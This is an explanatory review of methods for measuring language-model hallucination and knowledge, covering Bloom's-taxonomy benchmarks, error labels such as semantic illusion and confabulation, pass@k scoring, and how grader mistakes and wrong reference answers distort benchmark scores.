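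In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) wrote 10,158 multiple-choice questions about the culture of the Hakka people of Taiwan, with help from a language model and expert reviewers. They tested GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, first from memory and then with a system that retrieved passages from a Hakka knowledge base. The averages below, calculated from the published accuracies, show yet another pattern.

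| Level | From memory | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 71.6% | 94.3% |
| Understand | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Apply | 80.6% | 91.0% |
| Analyse | 81.5% | 90.7% |
| Evaluate | 85.3% | 90.8% |
| Create | 83.6% | 85.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models are more accurate at the lower cognitive levels, such as remembering. Their results support this only when the models could look things up. When they couldn't, all three models did worst at remembering, probably because their training data contained little about Hakka culture.

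Lee and colleagues also report that accuracy did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.065). But they combined the results with and without retrieval, which show opposite patterns that partly cancel out. The same test, an analysis of variance, shows a clear difference between levels when applied only to the results without retrieval (p < 0.001). The published analysis also appears to treat overall accuracy as a seventh level. Removing it raises p to about 0.08, so the difference in the combined results is still not significant.

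The order of difficulty can even vary between subjects in one study. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) compares four cognitive levels, with equal numbers of questions at each. In teaching, questions about remembering, understanding and applying were harder for models than those about analysing, but in diet, questions about remembering and applying were easier than those about analysing.

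Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *KoLA*, used only four levels: memorising, understanding, applying and creating. They spread 19 tasks across these levels and tested 28 models. Because the tasks had different scoring systems, they converted each model's result x on a task to a standard score,

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average result of all the models on that task and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary. They then rescaled the standard scores to run from 0 to 100. These scores show which models are relatively strong at each level. They can't show which level is hardest, since the average standard score on every task is zero.

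A model's rank sometimes differed sharply between cognitive levels. Cohere's model came third in memorising and 25th in creating, while Vicuna 13B came 26th in memorising and sixth in creating. The correlation between size and performance also differed with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Among models without this tuning, larger ones were generally better at memorising (a rank correlation of 0.79), but size had almost no correlation with applying knowledge (0.02). Among models with it, the correlations were 0.34 for memorising and 0.53 for applying knowledge.

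### Hallucination rates by level are scarce

These studies report accuracy or overall performance by level, which is only indirect evidence about hallucination. A multiple-choice test that requires an answer scores a wrong guess the same as a confident wrong answer. Published hallucination rates for each of Bloom's six levels are hard to find, even among studies from 2026.

*HalluWorld* (2026) divides its questions by type, which is the closest substitute for a split by Bloom's levels, although the categories don't match. In its tests set in a computer terminal, most models made few errors about what they could observe and about cause and effect, more about what had happened earlier, and by far the most on questions about uncertainty. Kimi-K2.6 hallucinated on 73.1% of the uncertainty questions. Comparisons between models need care because reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens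 per answer and standard models only 256.

*KGHaluBench* separates failures to recognise the subject of a question from errors about its details. Recognition failures fell from 54.75% among smaller models to 11.91% among larger commercial ones. Errors about details fell much less, and about 40% of the larger models' replies contained exactly one false detail. Different kinds of hallucination can therefore decline at different rates, although both of these mostly concern recall.

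KoLA's score for creating comes closer to measuring hallucination at a high cognitive level. Yu and colleagues give a model the beginning of a history, news story or work of fiction and have it write two continuations. For the first, T, the model has to imagine what happens next. For the second, Tₖ, it receives a list of the events in the human author's continuation, R. The score is

[sim(T, R) + sim(T, Tₖ) + sim(Tₖ, R)] / 3,

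where sim is a measure of how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. The comparison between T and Tₖ is the most original part. Because one model writes both, differences in style should matter less, and a large difference suggests that the model invented other events.

Human ratings give this comparison some support, with a correlation of 0.61 between its scores and people's judgements of how faithful the continuations were. However, the method works better for history than for fiction. A model that invents a negotiation during a real rebellion has made a factual error, but its score may also fall when it gives a novel a different plot from the author's, even though it has said nothing false.

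### Can models assign the levels reliably?

Results by cognitive level are only as reliable as the labels. Kumar, Gulwani and Singh (2025), in *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy*, found that the best language models they tested, when given no examples, matched the existing labels on 72–73% of 600 sentences.

Experts seem to agree with each other more often. In *Automated Educational Question Generation at Different Bloom's Skill Levels* (2024), experts assessed 2,550 questions written by language models and agreed on the cognitive level about 90% of the time. Depending on the set-up, between 60% and 74% of the good-quality questions were at the level the model had been asked for.

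Cao and colleagues relied on a model to write questions at the right cognitive level, and their human reviewers did not check the levels. The reviewers judged whether 200 questions from each new benchmark were relevant, answerable and correctly answered, and at least 94.5% passed each check. But some levels seem wrong in a published set of questions about the facial nerve. The "evaluating" question is about which part of the embryo the nerve develops from, which requires only recall. The "applying" and "analysing" questions are almost identical, and both are about what kind of damage weakens the upper and lower face on one side.

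Labelling programs may also rely more on a question's wording than on the thinking it requires. *Applying Text Mining to Analyze Human Question Asking in Creativity Research* (2025) describes a classifier that was about 80% accurate on its test set. The words that most influenced it included "what" and "who" for recall, "compare" for analysis and "why" for evaluation. Such a program might label "Why does altitude change the boiling point?" as evaluation, although answering it only requires an explanation.

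Even careful labellers can follow different rules. Puchert and colleagues class "What are the causes of climate change?" as analysis. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) prompts the labeller to choose the lowest level that fully accounts for the task. Under that rule, the question could count as recall, since many textbooks list the causes. *STEMVerse* (2026) instead bases the label on the main mental process, which leaves more room for judgement.

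A question's cognitive level depends on what the learner already knows. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026) describes labels as specific to the course and the teacher. A teacher knows whether the class has already worked through a problem. If it has, a correct answer may show only that students remember the solution. Outsiders rarely know whether a model has seen a problem in training, so they can't be sure that a question labelled "analyse" requires the model to analyse anything.

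Groups with some mistaken labels can still be informative if the mistakes are random. Suppose a model is right on 90% of recall questions and 60% of analysis questions, with equal numbers of each, and a labeller puts a random 27% of the questions in the wrong group. The measured accuracies would be about 82% and 68%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 14, but recall would still come out ahead. If the labeller instead tends to put hard recall questions under "analyse", it can make a gap appear where none exists.

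### Difficulty and creativity

A second reply is that Bloom's levels describe kinds of thinking, so they need not run from easy to hard. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) partly follows this approach by giving each question both a level and a difficulty, so an "apply" question can be easy, medium or hard. Yet it labels all "remember" questions easy, a rule its designers adopted with help from GPT-5.2. SimpleQA consists largely of recall questions, and GPT-4o got most of them wrong, so the rule may suit students who have just read the chapter better than it suits language models.

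KoLA offers some evidence that the levels are meaningful. Models that ranked highly on one task tended to rank highly on others at the same level, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the abilities are hierarchical. But performance on memorising tasks also correlated with performance on tasks at other levels, especially those involving concepts and reasoning. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect general ability, or the fact that a model can't reason about something it doesn't know.

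Results from the 2026 benchmark on teaching and diet suggest a similar dependence. A model that succeeded at a lower level also succeeded at higher ones at least 87% of the time, while a model that failed at one level succeeded at others no more than 34% of the time. Success at one level is therefore a good predictor of success at another, even though the levels don't form a consistent order of difficulty.

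The "create" level is the hardest to justify including in a test with fixed answers. Zhang and colleagues left it out because they had too few suitable exercises. Cao and colleagues kept it, but in their facial-nerve example the model chooses one of four proposed studies on restoring a patient's sense of taste rather than designing one. A specialist might reasonably prefer a different study from the one marked correct.

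The checks in StructEval make this problem worse. They keep questions whose answers are in the retrieved text, so they favour questions that require the least creativity. For example, they rejected a question about which instrument would make a song called "Seasons" more melancholic, because no document can confirm the answer.

Lee and colleagues also made their "create" questions multiple-choice, with experts deciding in advance which option was the most original and culturally appropriate. They argue that this makes scoring objective and lets other researchers repeat the test, but concede that it limits what the models can express and may underestimate their creativity. They recommend adding open-ended tasks for experts to judge. Until then, the results are best read as measuring how often a model chooses the option the experts preferred.

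Labels with these faults can still help with practical decisions. In the Hakka test, retrieval raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, with a gain of 23 points on recall questions and only 2 on those labelled "create". A museum might therefore decide that retrieval is worth paying for in a chatbot that answers visitors' factual questions, but perhaps not in one that helps curators choose between ideas for an exhibition.

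## Splitting scores by what the model knows

Retrieval can supply facts that a model never learned, as it probably did in the Hakka test. But a model can also get a question wrong when it knows the fact. Some researchers split hallucination scores by whether the model knows the fact, because the two kinds of error need different remedies.

Suppose Elena Marsh, the invented botanist, was born in Cardiff, but a model answers "Swansea" when a user asks where she was born. If the training text never mentioned her birthplace, the model needs a document, a web search or further training. If the text did mention it, and the model answers "Cardiff" when the question is worded slightly differently, rewording the question may be enough. An ordinary hallucination score records one wrong answer in both cases.

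Researchers cannot directly list the facts stored in a model, so they have to estimate what it knows, either from the subject of the question or from the model's other answers.

### Popularity as a stand-in for knowledge

The simplest estimate of how much a model knows about a subject is how well known the subject is. Famous people appear more often in training text, so a model has had more chances to learn about them. This fits ChatGPT's lower FActScore for obscure people and Kalai and colleagues' result on rarely mentioned birthdays.

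Popularity has practical advantages. A tester can sort the questions before running any model, and every model gets the same groups.

However, popularity is a property of the subject, not of each fact about it. Most texts about a famous singer mention her profession, but few mention her first school. Popularity also can't show that one model has learned a fact and another hasn't. Accuracy can fall with obscurity for reasons other than a gap in the model's memory, as it did for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Popularity therefore can't be used to tell whether a wrong answer about an obscure person is due to a missing fact or a slip.

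### Checking each fact on its own

A more direct method is to ask the model for the relevant facts separately. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that could fit either scientist, followed by a fact that rules out one of them. The model has to pick the scientist who fits the whole description. In separate questions, it has to recall facts about each scientist.

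In one of their examples, a model must choose whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate the theory of special relativity. The model may choose Einstein because its training text links him strongly to relativity, although it would answer correctly if asked directly who formulated the theory.

Hu and colleagues tested eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, all without web search. In the version that identifies the candidates only by name, between 2.50% and 37.23% of answers were wrong. The models made many of these errors even though they had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

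They found similar errors in answers to 500 questions about everyday choices. In a question of this kind, someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to get there too. Gemini made 18 mistakes on the 500 questions, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain these mistakes, since the questions require little more than common sense.

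Hu and colleagues explain such errors with a model of competing associations. If one association leads to the wrong answer and another to the right one, then, roughly,

P(wrong) / P(right) ≥ (frequency of the misleading association / frequency of the correct one) × (confidence in the wrong answer / confidence in the right one),

where the frequencies come from the training text and each confidence is how likely an association is to produce its answer. If the misleading association is 20 times as common and the confidences are equal, the model favours the wrong answer by at least 20 to 1.

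The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not make one candidate more plausible than the other. In the physicist example, this means the model effectively ignores the word "not". The formula therefore shows what happens when a model fails to use the decisive evidence, but not how often it fails. Hu and colleagues limit the assumption to pairs that rarely appear together in training text, and accept that a model may use the prompt properly if it has seen both in context.

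The separate questions are flawed too, because a model's answer to one wording is a poor guide to what it can answer. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports results for 15 models on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. Each model took the test in 32 configurations, which differed in the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. The reliability of a single configuration in identifying the questions that were hard for a model was at most 0.65 for any model, where 1 is perfect. Averaging all 32 configurations raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.

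### Three labels for a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues make repeated questioning part of their definitions. They ask a model the same question in many equivalent forms, without adding hints, and label the original error according to all the replies.

| Label | Rule | Replies about Elena Marsh's birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Not a hallucination | The reply to the original question is correct | "Cardiff" |
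| Semantic illusion | The original reply is wrong, but at least one other is correct | "Swansea" at first, then "Cardiff" when the user writes "Name the city where Elena Marsh was born" |
| Expressed uncertainty | No reply is correct, and at least one admits doubt | "Swansea", "Newport" and, once, "I don't know" |
| Confabulation | Every reply is wrong, and none admits doubt | "Swansea" every time, or a different wrong city each time |

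One correct reply is enough to classify the original error as a semantic illusion, however many other replies the model gives. For example, the model might give the correct answer, "Cardiff", once and say "I don't know" nine times. Kim and colleagues count only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations.

Both names come from research on people. In the classic semantic illusion, people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that Noah built it. Confabulation is a clinical term for false memories that fill a gap, often after brain damage, without intention to deceive.

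The labels depend on how many forms of the question the tester tries. If a new form gets a correct answer, a confabulation becomes a semantic illusion, but the reverse can't happen. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the model can't reach the fact. Kim and colleagues present the labels as diagnostic results rather than fixed properties of a model, because the model may store a fact that none of the tested wordings brings out.

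Their main experiments tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The models answered from memory. Each question had 30 paraphrases, which generative AI wrote and the researchers checked. They combined these with three instructions that asked only for an answer and five settings for how randomly the model chooses words, for a total of 450 combinations per question. In a second round, they used a fourth instruction that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

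Generating 450 replies to every test question would be too expensive for a company, but the labels stabilised with far fewer. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from the full set of 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The labels also held mostly steady when the random settings changed. Llama's labels agreed 85% of the time, even though its replies were word-for-word identical only 34% of the time. Kim and colleagues recommend using ten paraphrases with little or no randomness, and checking on one's own questions that the labels have stabilised.

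### Permission to say "I don't know"

The fourth instruction changed the results dramatically. The table shows how the errors divided among the three labels when the researchers used ten variants.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Allowing the model to say "I don't know" cut confabulations from 36% of errors to 4%. In nearly all of these cases, the model expressed uncertainty instead. Semantic illusions rose slightly, which is possible because the extra instruction also gives the model more chances to answer correctly.

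The result suggests that many apparently confident errors come from a model that would answer that it doesn't know if the instructions allowed it. Answer-only instructions such as "Output only the answer" made this difficult. In the standard prompt, the researchers also asked for the model's best guess and a confidence percentage, and they counted a reply as uncertain only if the model refused or gave 0%. The models usually gave wrong answers high percentages, so a less strict cut-off might not have changed many labels.

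But the drop to 4% does not mean that users would see fewer false answers. One "I don't know" is enough to change a question's label, even if the model gave a confident wrong answer to the original question. For example, someone who asked about Elena Marsh in the ordinary way would still have read "Swansea". Under the answer-only instructions, just 2% of errors were expressed uncertainty, so the other 30 percentage points in that group must have come from questions that the model had answered wrongly, without any sign of doubt, in every earlier condition.

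The low figure is relevant to a company that can add the instruction to its chatbot. Even then, the company would need to count how often the model says "I don't know" to the question as users ask it, as benchmarks that report abstentions do. It would also need to check whether the instruction makes the model withhold correct answers, which the table can't show because it covers only questions the model originally got wrong.

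### Which errors programs can detect and correct

Kim and colleagues also used the labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of the detectors rely on a measure of the model's uncertainty, such as its stated doubt, disagreement between its answers or patterns in its internal activity. The table shows their results. A higher hallucination score means the detector rates an error as more likely.

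| Instructions and result | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only: average hallucination score | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Answer only: errors missed | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| "I don't know" allowed: average hallucination score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| "I don't know" allowed: errors missed | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues regard this as a failure because they do not class expressed uncertainty as hallucination. A detector could score well on a benchmark by flagging replies that already warn the user of uncertainty, while still missing confident errors.

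That concern is reasonable, but these figures support it only weakly. The methods varied so much that the standard deviations, between 0.20 and 0.25 under the answer-only instructions, are larger than the gaps between the averages. The 0.61 also comes from the smallest group, which contains 2% of the errors. With "I don't know" allowed, most of the errors in the expressed uncertainty group were replies that originally sounded confident, so flagging them would help the reader.

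Kim and colleagues conclude that confabulations are harder to detect than semantic illusions under both sets of instructions. This was true of all the methods taken together, though the gap was only about 6% under the answer-only instructions. But under those instructions, the seven uncertainty-based detectors missed slightly fewer confabulations than semantic illusions. When the model could say "I don't know", they did much worse on the confabulations that remained, missing half of them, but these made up only 4% of errors.

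The best signal depended on the label. Doubt in the wording of a reply was best for finding expressed uncertainty and worst for finding confabulations, which by definition express none. Signals from inside the model were best for finding confabulations. Comparing several answers worked best for correcting semantic illusions, as expected, because the answers vary on those errors.

The clearest difference was in correction. Under the answer-only instructions, the uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, which supports the idea that correcting confabulations requires new information. Most still remained wrong, and Kim and colleagues suggest that these methods often add information without checking whether it includes the missing fact.

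Part of the difference follows from how the labels are defined. A semantic illusion is a question that the model has already answered correctly at least once in another form, so almost any method that makes it try again has some chance of success. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods received only the original question, never the paraphrases or labels, and that the difference persists for methods that don't use paraphrases. That rules out a leak of information, but not the simpler explanation that questions a model sometimes gets right are easier to correct. Asking the model a paraphrase of the question would be a useful baseline for judging the 29.5%.

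### Knowledge or a lucky guess

One correct reply is thin evidence that a model knows something. If the question mentions that Elena Marsh was born in a Welsh city, a model that has never encountered her could choose one of the seven Welsh cities at random and be right one time in seven. If each guess has a chance g of being right, and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one correct reply in n tries is

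1 − (1 − g)ⁿ.

| Chance that each guess is right | At least one right in 10 | At least one right in 30 | At least three right in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | Less than 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 1% |
| 14% (one in seven) | 79% | 99% | 16% |

If a pure guess has a 5% chance of being correct on each try, ten tries would lead to 40% of pure guesses being classified as semantic illusions, and thirty tries would lead to 79%. Some of what Kim and colleagues call accessible knowledge may therefore be lucky guessing.

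They did check whether the paraphrases gave the answers away. For each question Q, correct answer A and paraphrase V, they calculated

log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q),

which is positive if the paraphrase makes the correct answer more likely than the original wording did. The values clustered around zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations. This is good evidence against hints in the paraphrases, but a guess can succeed without any hint.

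Other results suggest that a constant 5% chance of a lucky guess is unlikely to explain most cases. As the researchers added paraphrases, the rate at which confabulations became semantic illusions levelled off at between 18% and 24%. If every remaining confabulation had an independent 5% chance per try, about 64% of those left after ten tries would have become semantic illusions by the thirtieth. A model that guesses "Swansea" once will tend to guess it again, so real guesses are not independent, and this repetition also reduces the number of lucky hits.

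The typical semantic illusion also had more than one correct reply. The median was about 17% of variants for Gemma (roughly five out of thirty) and 13% for Llama (roughly four). Thirty guesses that each had a 5% chance of being right would produce four or more correct replies only about 6% of the time, but with a one-in-seven chance they would produce about four on average. Luck therefore remains a plausible explanation when a question has few likely answers, or when only one or two replies were right.

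None of the checks described above measures how often a question gets a correct reply by luck. A useful control would be to add questions about invented people and assign each one an answer at random. Any correct reply to these questions would be a guess, so the share of them with at least one correct reply would show how often this happens.

Requiring three correct replies out of ten would nearly eliminate guesses with a 5% chance of being right, as the table shows, but it would also discard many real semantic illusions. If a model gives a fact it has learned in only 15% of its replies, it would pass this test on about 18% of such questions. Publishing the share of correct replies for each question would remove the need to choose a threshold, and would distinguish a fact the model gives nine times in ten from one it gives once in thirty.

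The size of the models tested is another reason for caution. Kim and colleagues confirmed that labels stabilise similarly for Phi-3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B, but they evaluated the detection and correction methods only on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Larger models hold more facts and may abstain more readily, so their mix of errors could be quite different. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that models from the leading companies also misuse facts they can recall, but the results do not show what share of those models' ordinary factual errors are semantic illusions.

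### Few studies separate these errors

Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers about text from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 32, or 35%, defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 36 counted any factual error, 19 counted text that was unfaithful to a source, and 4 counted contradictions within a reply.

They also ran a small survey of 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen chose availability of knowledge (whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it) as one of the most important ways to classify hallucinations.

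Few papers check whether rewording a question would fix an error before they conclude that the model needs outside knowledge. The headline figure for this problem is 11% of the papers, but it counts only those that had passed two earlier filters on how they treated confidence and uncertainty. Of all 91 papers, the reviewers classed 48 as needing outside knowledge or retraining to fix all the errors, and 41 of those 48 did not test rewording. Such a test would not apply to some of the 41, so its absence isn't always a mistake.

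Testing with ten paraphrases first can save money, because it is often cheaper than building a search system or retraining a model and can show which errors might not need either. But paraphrasing doesn't give a live chatbot a way to pick out the reply to trust. If Llama answers correctly in four replies out of thirty, a user who sees all thirty still has to recognise the right ones.

### Right once and right every time

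Someone who relies on a model needs it to be right every time, not just once in thirty attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, measures this kind of reliability on easy tasks. Its 544 prompts cover 20 basic abilities and form 136 families of four closely related prompts. For example, a model has to count the coffee mugs without steam in the foreground of a picture, or list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

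The benchmark compares two ways of scoring repeated attempts. Pass@4 counts a success if at least one of four attempts is right, while pass⁴ requires all four to be right. If each attempt is independent and has a probability p of success, then

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴ and pass⁴ = p⁴.

A model that is right 80% of the time would score 99.8% on pass@4 and 41% on pass⁴. The family version of pass⁴ also requires the model to succeed across the related prompts. The rule for a semantic illusion resembles pass@4, since one correct reply is enough.

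Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right, and all five scored 100% on the family version of pass@4. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently. Twelve models compared in one of the paper's charts ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% on this stricter measure, but all scored at least 98.5% when one success was enough.

*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. It also states that the best model gets about one easy question in thirteen wrong. That figure applies to families of prompts, and a single error can fail a whole family, so the share of wrong answers is much lower. With only 136 families, a score of 92.4% also has a margin of error of about 4 or 5 percentage points, so small differences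 between the leading models mean little.

The benchmark is only indirect evidence about factual knowledge, because 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. Counting mugs in an image, for example, doesn't test whether a model can recall facts from its training. Extra reasoning time helped much less with these visual tasks than with text and symbols. The results do show that a model that succeeds on one attempt can fail on the next, even when the task needs no specialist knowledge.

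They also overstate how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues wrote new starting prompts but kept only those on which at least one of five models failed at least once in four attempts. The task also had to be simple and relatable, and a failure had to seem absurd. These rules suit a search for weaknesses, but they exclude many easy questions that every model answers reliably. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more everyday questions that current models get wrong, so future versions may contain an even higher share of known failures.

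## How graders and question sets change the scores

Google and Artificial Analysis rank two Google models in opposite orders. Anews' *US tech giant Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports Google's claim that Carbon makes about half as many unsupported claims as Gemini 4 Argon in internal tests. But on AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Carbon a hallucination rate of 11% and Argon 4%.

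Both results could be right, because the two tests may use different questions, graders and definitions of an error. But if these choices affect which model scores better, a hallucination score may depend on the test as much as on the model.

### What a grader's mistakes do to a score

A grader model usually receives the question, the reference answer, the reply and instructions on what counts as a match. These instructions vary between benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes the grading prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The grader must pick out the final answer, compare it with the reference answer and accept numbers within a small margin of error. Under that rule, a grader might accept "25" for the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, but the same answer is only partly correct on AA-Omniscience.

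Even with clear instructions, graders make mistakes. Suppose that 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the grader catches all 50 but also flags 4% of the 950 good ones. It then reports 50 + 38 = 88 errors, a rate of 8.8% instead of 5%. In general,

reported rate = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f,

where e is the true error rate, m the share of wrong answers the grader misses and f the share of good answers it wrongly flags.

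The same grader distorts low error rates much more than high ones:

| True error rate | Reported rate (f = 4%, m = 0) | Flagged answers that are in fact good |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% | 80% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 43% |
| 30% | 32.8% | 9% |

When a grader marks correct answers as errors, a model with a 1% error rate can appear to make more than half as many errors as a model with a 5% rate, although it actually makes a fifth as many. As models improve, the grader's mistakes account for a growing share of their reported errors.

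If a grader treats all models alike, their ranking stays the same. But a grader may wrongly flag one model's answers more often than another's, perhaps because that model words them unusually. Suppose it flags 4% of the good answers from a model with a true error rate of 3%, and 1% of the good answers from a model with a true error rate of 5%. The reported error rates are then 6.9% and 6.0%, so the model with fewer true errors ranks lower.

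A grader's two kinds of mistake can also cancel out. If it misses a fifth of the wrong answers and flags 1% of the good ones, it will report a true error rate of 5% as 4.95%, even though nearly a fifth of the answers it flags are good. Something similar may explain why Min and colleagues' automated grader came within two points of the human FActScores despite being less reliable on individual claims.

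### Checking a grader against people

To test a grader, researchers have people grade some of the same answers and compare the verdicts. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which they agree. In the example with 88 reported errors, the grader agrees with a perfect human grader on 962 of 1,000 answers, or 96.2%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that approved every answer would agree on 95%.

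Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement two graders would reach if each flagged its usual share of answers at random. Here p_e is 0.05 × 0.088 + 0.95 × 0.912, or 0.871, so kappa is about 0.71. The grader that approves everything has a kappa of 0.

Neither figure is enough to correct a hallucination rate, because the correction needs both kinds of mistake separately:

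e = (reported rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

With a reported rate of 8.8%, f = 4% and m = 0, this gives back the true 5%. But f is an estimate too. If people check 200 good answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged 8, the 95% Wilson interval for f runs from about 2% to 7.7%. The corrected error rate could then be anywhere from about 1% to 7%, even if the grader never misses an error. Checking 200 answers may be enough to reject a bad grader, but it isn't enough to tell which of two good models is better when their scores are close.

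Human graders are also imperfect, particularly on long replies. For example, some claims that Min and colleagues' annotators marked as unsupported turned out to be annotation mistakes or matters of opinion.

### Three graders for one benchmark

AA-Omniscience has had three graders in its first year. Jackson and colleagues compared four candidates' grades with manual grades and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades agreed most closely with the manual ones. They rejected GPT-5, a much stronger model on most tests. When Google withdrew that version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Artificial Analysis replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and in August 2026 it switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

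Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote in its announcement of the August change that it chose the new grader because it agreed strongly with human judgement, and that the effect on scores was small. Most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, the largest gain was 2.7 points, and the same models stayed at the top.

This is weaker evidence of stability than it appears. At the time, accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 8% of the Intelligence Index and the hallucination rate 4%. If nothing else changed, a model's hallucination rate could have shifted by almost 25 points without moving the index by a full point. A shift that large is unlikely, but only before-and-after figures for AA-Omniscience could rule it out. The update also replaced the graders of two other tests and the dataset of a third, so the overall movement in the index can't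 be traced to one cause.

A grader may also favour models from its own family. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges from different companies on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, but it uses a single grader on AA-Omniscience. A single grader is easier to defend for short answers, because checking a date against a reference depends less on taste than judging a presentation does. Still, the AA-Omniscience grader was a Google model until August 2026 and is now an OpenAI model, and each has graded its own company's models.

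Jackson and colleagues also ran some models ten times to see how much the scores varied. They report a standard deviation below 0.005 for the Omniscience Index. The index runs from −100 to 100, and changing one of the 6,000 answers would move it by more than that. They probably mean 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1, which would put the standard deviation below half a point on the index.

The half-point variation between runs is small enough to justify testing each model only once. However, repeated runs with the same grader and questions can't reveal mistakes the grader makes every time, or how the scores would change with other questions. Treating the 6,000 questions as a random sample of all the questions that could have been asked gives a standard error of about one point for Claude 4.1 Opus's index of 4.8, twice the variation between runs.

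Two organisations sometimes run the same tasks differently. GDP.pdf, from the company Surge AI, has 100 tasks that test how well models answer questions about long professional documents. Surge AI gives models the original PDF files and grades their replies with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis gives models the extracted text, plus page images for those that can read them, and grades with GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

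Automatic graders that follow fixed rules can also be wrong. SciCode tests whether models can write scientific code, and until September 2026 Artificial Analysis failed some correct solutions because they took longer than 60 seconds to run.

### When the reference answer is wrong

A grader that follows its instructions perfectly will still mark a correct reply as wrong if the reference answer is mistaken. The prompt for Humanity's Last Exam forbids the grader to argue for any answer other than the reference. This keeps the grader's own errors out of the score, but the question writers' errors still affect it.

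Wrong reference answers, like the grader's false alarms, matter most for the best models. If 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, a model that knew every answer would score about 97%. For a model that gets 30% right, the same mistakes would lower the score by about one point. SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues' cleaned-up version, is meant to be more reliable, but it has 1,000 questions instead of 4,326. A model's scores on the two versions can differ because of the corrections or because of the questions removed.

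A public argument in 2026 about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, partly concerned wrong reference answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times. Oumi entered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions as Google searches and used its own model, HallOumi, to check the results. The summaries were correct 85% of the time in October, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% of the time in February, when they used Gemini 3.

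Google's spokesman objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and doesn't reflect what people search for. Errors in the benchmark could account for part of the 9% error rate but probably not most of it. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong and the summaries were right on every one of those questions, the true error rate would still be about 6%. The Decoder adds that HallOumi can make mistakes too, and that two identical searches seconds apart can produce different summaries.

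Google's second objection is stronger when people apply the 9% to all searches. Landymore, in *Analysis Finds That Google's AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation*, multiplies the error rate by roughly five trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The arithmetic is correct, since 9% of five trillion is 450 billion a year, or about 51 million an hour. But the estimate assumes that every search produces a summary and that the average search is as hard as a SimpleQA question. SimpleQA's designers deliberately kept hard questions, while many searches are only for a website's address.

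Landymore also reports that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own test. Google replies that AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results. The same model's error rate can therefore be 9% or 28%, depending on the test and whether the model can search.

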